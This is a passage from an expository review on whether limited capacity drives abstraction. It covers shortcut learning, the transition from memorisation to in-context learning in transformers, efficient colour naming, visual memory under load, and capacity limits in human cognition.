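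The theory only partly conflicts with the capacity threshold claim, because it assumes a fixed number of bits per input. A network therefore has to give up details to make room for broad features. In the deep belief networks, however, the fitted value of g fell as the data broadened, meaning that the codes used more bits. In one series, adding photographs made the representation collapse, which the researchers attribute to the data being too varied for the networks' limited capacity.

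### Shortcuts that cost bits in every environment

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, measure variety by the number of environments a learner meets. A rule such as "grass means cow" needs one correction for beaches, another for snow, and so on. Let L₀ be the bits needed for the shortcut, c_min the fewest bits any further correction takes, and L_inv the bits needed for a model that works everywhere. The general model is shorter once the number of environments exceeds

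E* = (L_inv − L₀) / c_min

In the earlier example, a grass detector takes 20 bits and a cow-shape detector takes 200. If each environment adds a 10-bit correction to the grass detector, the crossover comes at 18 environments, by the same break-even calculation as for the plural rule. This assumes that the corrections have nothing in common. If one short rule generates many of them, the crossover comes at a larger number of environments.

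A learner that doesn't correct its shortcut uses extra bits on its predictions instead. Suppose one cue always gives the right answer, while another gives the right answer in one environment and the wrong one in the other. If the environments are equally common and the learner can't tell which it is in, the unreliable cue provides no information about the answer. Relying on it wastes 1 bit per case, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 cases. A learner that uses the reliable cue needs extra bits only to learn the rule, and the number of bits typically grows with the logarithm of the number of cases.

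A cue that predicts the label in every environment isn't necessarily a useful concept. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that a mark left by the camera could be such a cue.

They expect abundant capacity to lower the penalty for storing corrections and so raise E*, the number of environments at which the crossover occurs. The formula supports this only if the penalty for corrections falls relative to the penalty for the general model. If the penalty for every stored bit falls by the same factor, E* doesn't change.

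Dittrich and Kinne make four predictions:

- Models that predict well for their size or computing budget lose less accuracy when conditions change.
- When a shortcut reverses between environments, its extra cost grows in proportion to their number, while the cost of a general solution grows more slowly.
- Networks become insensitive to the particular changes they met in training.
- Learners that explore actively rely less on shortcuts than learners that only watch.

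They propose testing these predictions with images in which a misleading colour cue reverses, and with recordings of the brain's response to unexpected stimuli. For the first prediction, they would count a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 models as evidence against the theory. They report no results from these tests.

### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

An earlier experiment comes close to testing the crossover, using tasks instead of environments. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, in which a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task was a linear regression problem with eight hidden coefficients. A transformer received up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs and had to predict each output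 from the examples before it.

The training tasks came from a fixed list, but the examples were always new. A network could either memorize the list and use the task that best fitted the examples, or estimate the coefficients from the examples by ridge regression, which works for any task. Both strategies have exact formulas, so the researchers could compare the network's predictions with those of each strategy.

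With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error matched that of recall, and it did badly on new tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks as well as ridge regression did. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training on more examples of each task without adding tasks. The extra examples made the network's predictions more like recall below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

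The causal claim requires this test because the dataset grew without becoming more varied. If an excess of data caused the general solution, more examples should have favoured it at any number of tasks. Below the threshold number of tasks, more examples made the general solution less likely.

Description length doesn't explain the switch either, because recall gives the shorter description. With 32,768 tasks, a network that has stored the list needs at most 15 bits from the examples to identify the task, while ridge regression needs about 22 to estimate the coefficients. Recall would therefore use about 7 fewer bits per sequence. The network saw each task in about 3,900 sequences, so recall would shorten the description by about 27,000 bits per task, far more than it takes to store the task's eight coefficients. Raventós and colleagues also note that solutions with a lower training loss than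 ridge regression existed.

### Whether variety works by filling storage

Some results suggest that the network stopped recalling tasks because the list no longer fitted in its weights. A smaller transformer, with about an eighth as many parameters, had a threshold about an eighth as high, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger transformer had no effect on its threshold.

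A rough calculation suggests that the lists would have fitted in the networks. Rounding each coefficient to 8 bits adds far less error than the noise in the examples, so a task takes about 64 bits. The table assumes that the networks could store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, as in several of the earlier measurements. The last row comes from a later experiment by Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

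| Network | Threshold | Bits to store at the threshold | Estimated storage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, smaller | 2,048 to 4,096 tasks | 130,000 to 260,000 | 390,000 to 710,000 |
| Raventós and colleagues, larger | 16,384 to 32,768 tasks | 1.0 to 2.1 million | 3.1 to 5.7 million |
| Nguyen and Reddy | About 10,000 labels | 10,000 | 0.6 to 1.1 million |

At the lowest earlier estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, the regression tasks would barely fit. The effect of task size is harder to reconcile with a storage limit. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of coefficients per task from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from about 16,384 tasks to 32,768 and 65,536. Tasks with more coefficients take more room, so the threshold should have fallen if a fixed amount of storage set it.

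They also considered whether the network only had a blurred memory of the tasks. They built a version of recall that replaced each remembered task with a range of tasks similar to it. The transformer still did better than this version, even when they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

Nguyen and Reddy tested the capacity explanation directly. Their network saw 100 items with random yes-or-no labels and had to label one of them again. It could copy the label from its input, which works for any item, or memorise the label of every item in the training set. The network memorised when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more, although the network could have stored many times 10,000 labels.

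Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between two parts of the network. In a simplified version, the strength β with which the network matches an item to its copy in the input grows at the rate

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × w × e^β

Here w is the weight given to the copied label, N is the number of items shown, and c₁ measures the error that memorisation has not yet removed. As the memorising part improves, c₁ shrinks and the copying part learns more slowly. If memorisation is nearly perfect before the copying part has formed, copying never develops. Showing more items slows memorisation, which gives copying time to form. Near the threshold, networks trained from different random starting weights usually ended up either memorising or copying, and rarely with a mixture of the two.

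Capacity still matters in this account because if the memorising part can't learn all the labels, c₁ never reaches zero and copying always develops eventually. Nguyen and Reddy note that a network's design determines whether speed or capacity sets its threshold.

A general solution can also be temporary. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes how, with a given number of tasks, long enough training shifts a network from general predictions to recall. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that both speed and capacity matter in such cases. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which the chance of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The sequences came from K sources, each with its own table of probabilities. A network could identify the source and recall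 its table, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also works for new sources.

Below a lower threshold for K, the networks went on to memorise the tables. Above it, they learned the general method, after about the same training time for any number of sources. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy described. But when K was just above the lower threshold, further training replaced the general method with recall. Halving the remaining distance between K and an upper threshold made the general method last about four times as long.

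Above the upper threshold, the researchers expect the general method to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve individual sources. This prediction is less certain because it extrapolates from training runs of limited length. If it is right, variety lets the general method develop in these networks, and limited capacity stops further training from replacing it.

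## Evidence from human perception and language

People have measurable limits on what they can perceive and remember, so researchers can test the capacity threshold claim on them too. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons encode signals as efficiently as possible. It implies that a neuron should not repeat information that other neurons already carry. Suppose two neighbouring cells in the eye each signal light or dark equally often, and agree 90% of the time. Their signals take 2 bits to send separately but together carry only about 1.47 bits of information. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, describe the hypothesis as very productive for understanding early vision in many species. But removing this kind of redundancy loses no information, so it doesn't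 produce a concept.

### Colour words and the information bottleneck

People can tell apart far more colours than they have everyday words for, so a colour vocabulary is a lossy code. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested how good these codes are. They used a survey in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 colour chips, and added similar data for English. They compared each language with the information bottleneck's theoretical optimum as follows:

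1. Represent the colour a speaker has in mind, M, as a small cloud of probability around a chip, using a standard model of colour perception.
2. Estimate how often people need to talk about each colour.
3. Calculate the complexity of the vocabulary, I(M;W), which is how many bits a word W carries about what the speaker has in mind.
4. Calculate its accuracy, I(W;U), which is how many bits the word gives a listener about the colour U.
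5. Find the value of β at which the language comes nearest to minimising I(M;W) − β I(W;U), and measure how far it falls short.

The average shortfall was 0.18 bits. This is equivalent to a language's words giving listeners 0.18 fewer bits about the colour than the best possible language that is equally complex. To check that the test wasn't too lenient, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the colour wheel. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary scored better than every variant.

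The fitted values of β averaged 1.03, just above 1, the point where a single word for all colours would be best. As β rises from 1, the best vocabulary gains categories at a series of critical points. The order roughly matches one that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 from a comparison of languages: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. New categories are weak at first. Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, each have six main colour categories, and in the theory both fall just past the point where blue appears. Dyimini is slightly further past it, and its speakers have a clear category for blue, while speakers of Agarabi agree less about it.

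The theory makes one incorrect prediction, that yellow appears first, followed by black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have black, white and red without a dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient but not optimal.

The results fit SELECTION well, because the vocabularies keep most of the information about colour that their complexity allows. They are much weaker evidence that a shortage of capacity creates categories. The calculation allowed up to 330 words, one for each chip, so the categories stayed broad because of the penalty on complexity, not because of a limit on the number of words. The researchers also fitted β to each language instead of measuring speakers' memory. Speakers of languages with few colour words presumably have much the same brains as speakers of English, so brain capacity can't explain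 why English has more. The survey also recorded each language at only one stage, so it doesn't show any of them gaining a word.

### How vocabularies become efficient

A possible weakness is that Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated how often people need each colour from the naming data themselves. They guarded against overfitting by testing on languages left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that people need all colours equally often, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24 bits, but the mismatch between real and predicted categories rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical. The finding that languages are efficient is therefore fairly robust, while the prediction of their particular categories depends more on how often people need each colour. A companion paper, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), argues that both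 influences shape the categories.

The linguist Stephen Levinson objected that the theory explains the variety of languages but not the process that produces them. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, looked for that process in learning. They simulated a learner acquiring colour words and found that learning alone can make a vocabulary efficient if learners generalise from one colour to another in the same way speakers extend words.

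Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication*, reached a different conclusion. When their networks both learned from earlier generations and communicated with each other, they developed efficient vocabularies that resembled human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone gave this result as clearly. The two studies may disagree because they used different simulated learners. Neither study followed real children.

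Efficient colour naming may not require human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it meant. The networks' vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy about as human ones do, but this depended crucially on communication through discrete symbols. This gives CAUSE some support, because restricting the channel changed the code. However, the restriction applied to the messages between networks, not to how much either network could store.

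### Memory errors under load

Bates and Jacobs treat visual memory as a channel with limited capacity and use rate-distortion theory to predict its errors. Suppose the leaves of some plants average 50 mm in width and follow a normal distribution, and someone has to remember a leaf of 70 mm. If the penalty is the squared error and the memory has R bits for that leaf, the best code gives an average remembered width of

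50 + 20 × (1 − 2^(−2R))

If the person has 4 bits in total and divides them equally among the plants in view, the remembered width moves towards the average as the number of plants grows:

| Plants in view | Bits per plant | Average remembered width of the 70 mm leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 69.9 mm |
| 2 | 2 | 68.8 mm |
| 4 | 1 | 65.0 mm |
| 8 | 0.5 | 60.0 mm |

The shift has no threshold because, as with the weather station, the information exceeds capacity in every row. A heavier load only makes the shift larger. If the plants come in a narrow kind and a broad kind, memories shift towards the average of the nearer kind instead.

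Bates and Jacobs found the same tendency in neural networks that compressed pictures into a noisy code and then reconstructed them. They lowered the networks' capacity by penalising information in the code. The pictures showed potted plants that varied in leaf width. When the widths fell into two groups, low-capacity networks produced little more than two pictures, one typical of each group. This bias towards typical pictures grew gradually as capacity fell. With photographs of fruit, low-capacity networks produced one average apple, one average tomato and one average banana, while networks with more capacity began to distinguish varieties. The training had specified these categories by penalising confusion between kinds of fruit much more heavily than pixel errors.

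In a separate simulation, errors increased as the number of plants in a picture rose from one to six, even among networks of the same capacity. It measured the size of the errors but not whether they moved towards category averages. The link between load and category bias comes from the theory, which implies that each item gets fewer bits when there are more items.

Experiments on people support several parts of this account. Bates and Jacobs describe one in which participants learned to sort plants by leaf width, while leaf angle was irrelevant. In a later memory test, they remembered width more accurately than before and angle less accurately, as SELECTION predicts. Timothy Brady and George Alvarez found that people remember an object's size as closer to the average for its category than it was. In another experiment, people remembered coloured circles better when certain colours usually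 came in pairs. The improvement disappeared on trials without the pairing, because people had learned a regularity that saved space and their capacity had not changed.

A shift towards the average doesn't by itself prove that memory has limited capacity, because someone with a noisy memory who makes the best possible guess will also lean towards what is typical. But if items share a limited capacity, errors should grow as people remember more of them, whereas the noise explanation needs the extra assumption that noise grows with each item. Limited capacity also implies that memory should get steadily worse as the range of possible widths grows, and Bates and Jacobs report that experimental data fit this prediction better than they fit the noise explanation.

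The participants in such experiments are mostly adults who already have the categories or learn them from the experimenter. A heavy load makes people rely more on these categories, but that doesn't show that load made people form them.

Bates and Jacobs suggest how memories could become more abstract over time. Recent experiences are more likely to be useful, so the brain could keep them in detail and free space by replacing older ones with short summaries. They cite evidence that people confuse similar-sounding words in short-term memory but words with similar meanings in long-term memory. This pattern fits a continuous transfer of capacity from old memories to new ones, not a point where memory fills up. The account is a conjecture, and the summaries might use concepts the person already had.

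Long-term memory also holds much detail. In an experiment by Talia Konkle and colleagues, people viewed 2,800 photographs of objects for three seconds each. The researchers' estimates imply that people would still recognise many of them a day later. Recognition was worse when more of the photographs came from the same category, and it depended more on how different the objects were in kind than on how different they looked. People therefore organise these memories by concept while retaining information about thousands of individual objects.

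### How much detail people want in a cause

People also choose coarse categories when explaining why things happen. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) discuss a philosopher's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. One could explain the pecking by the target's being red, or by a finer variable that separates scarlet from other reds.

Suppose a quarter of the targets are scarlet, a quarter are other reds and half are not red. The finer variable, which distinguishes all three groups, takes 1.5 bits, while the coarser one, which distinguishes only red from not red, takes 1 bit. If the pigeon pecks at every red target, each variable provides 1 bit about whether it will peck. If it pecks only at scarlet targets, the finer variable provides 0.81 bits and the coarser one 0.31.

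Kinney and Lombrozo predicted that people would prefer the coarser variable when it loses no information, and would accept some loss when the missing detail doesn't affect their decisions. For instance, someone choosing only between scarlet and green targets can safely treat "red" as the cause even if the pigeon ignores other reds. In six studies with 2,364 participants, people's judgments agreed with the theory, both when they evaluated causal claims and when they produced their own.

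These results support SELECTION, with a person's decisions acting as the relevance variable. They give less support to CAUSE. A choice between two and three kinds of target puts almost no strain on memory, so a preference for the coarser variable looks more like the preference for simple solutions in networks with spare capacity.

### Generalization as the cause of limited capacity

Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, reverse the usual order of explanation. They argue that people can process only a few things at once because the brain represents things in ways that generalise. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who wrote in 1956 about two similar limits. People can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and when they identify tones by pitch, they pass on only about 2.5 bits, enough to tell apart about six tones. Miller suspected that the similarity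 was a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues find it puzzling that a brain with such a large long-term memory has such severe limits, and explain them as follows:

1. Nobody can learn a separate code for every possible object. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions make 1,000 combinations, but only 30 features.
2. The brain therefore represents a new object by combining codes for its features. It also gives similar features similar codes, so that knowing red berries are poisonous makes someone wary of orange ones.
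3. Codes that share parts or resemble each other are easy to confuse. When several objects are present, it becomes hard to keep track of which colour belongs in which position.
4. Each further object adds to the confusion, so accuracy falls sharply after the first few.

Frankland and colleagues showed the trade-off in a simulation. Each item had two features with 256 possible values each, and they varied how much the codes for neighbouring values overlapped. A moderate overlap was best for judging which of two items was more like a third, but overlap made it harder to identify a particular item. With very little overlap, the model could pick out one item from 256, which takes 8 bits. As the overlap grew, its performance fell to about 3 bits or less, whatever the number of items.

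They then built a neural network with codes modelled on grid cells, which help animals represent their location. It reproduced human limits on remembering coloured squares, identifying tones and judging the number of objects in a display. Like people, it remembered up to three or four squares almost perfectly and did much worse with more.

*Bound by semanticity* (2026) supports the argument with a proof that any model with a limited ability to compare distant items faces a trade-off between generalising and identifying. It also predicts that the capacity to process n inputs at once falls in proportion to 1/n. A small ReLU network followed the same laws.

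People's tendency to treat two stimuli alike falls roughly exponentially as the difference between them grows. Sims (2018) attributes this pattern to efficient coding with limited capacity, whereas Frankland and colleagues assume the pattern and derive a limit on processing from it. Evidence that strong generalization goes together with low capacity would therefore fit both theories.

The theories partly agree, since both begin with scarcity. Frankland and colleagues argue that learners need codes that generalise partly because they have limited resources for representing the world, and partly because they lack the time to experience every combination of features, so they have too little data about most combinations. The capacity threshold claim instead attributes abstraction to having too much data.

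Frankland and colleagues expect practice to weaken the limit because, after enough experience with a particular combination, the brain can give it its own code. That code is easier to keep separate from others but less useful for new combinations. This could explain why familiar words are easier to hold in mind than unfamiliar strings of letters. But ordinary efficient coding also predicts better memory for familiar things, because they can have shorter codes. To establish whether the capacity limit or the concepts came first, researchers would have to follow learners who don't yet have the relevant concepts, unlike the people in Miller's tasks, who had known their colours and numbers for years.
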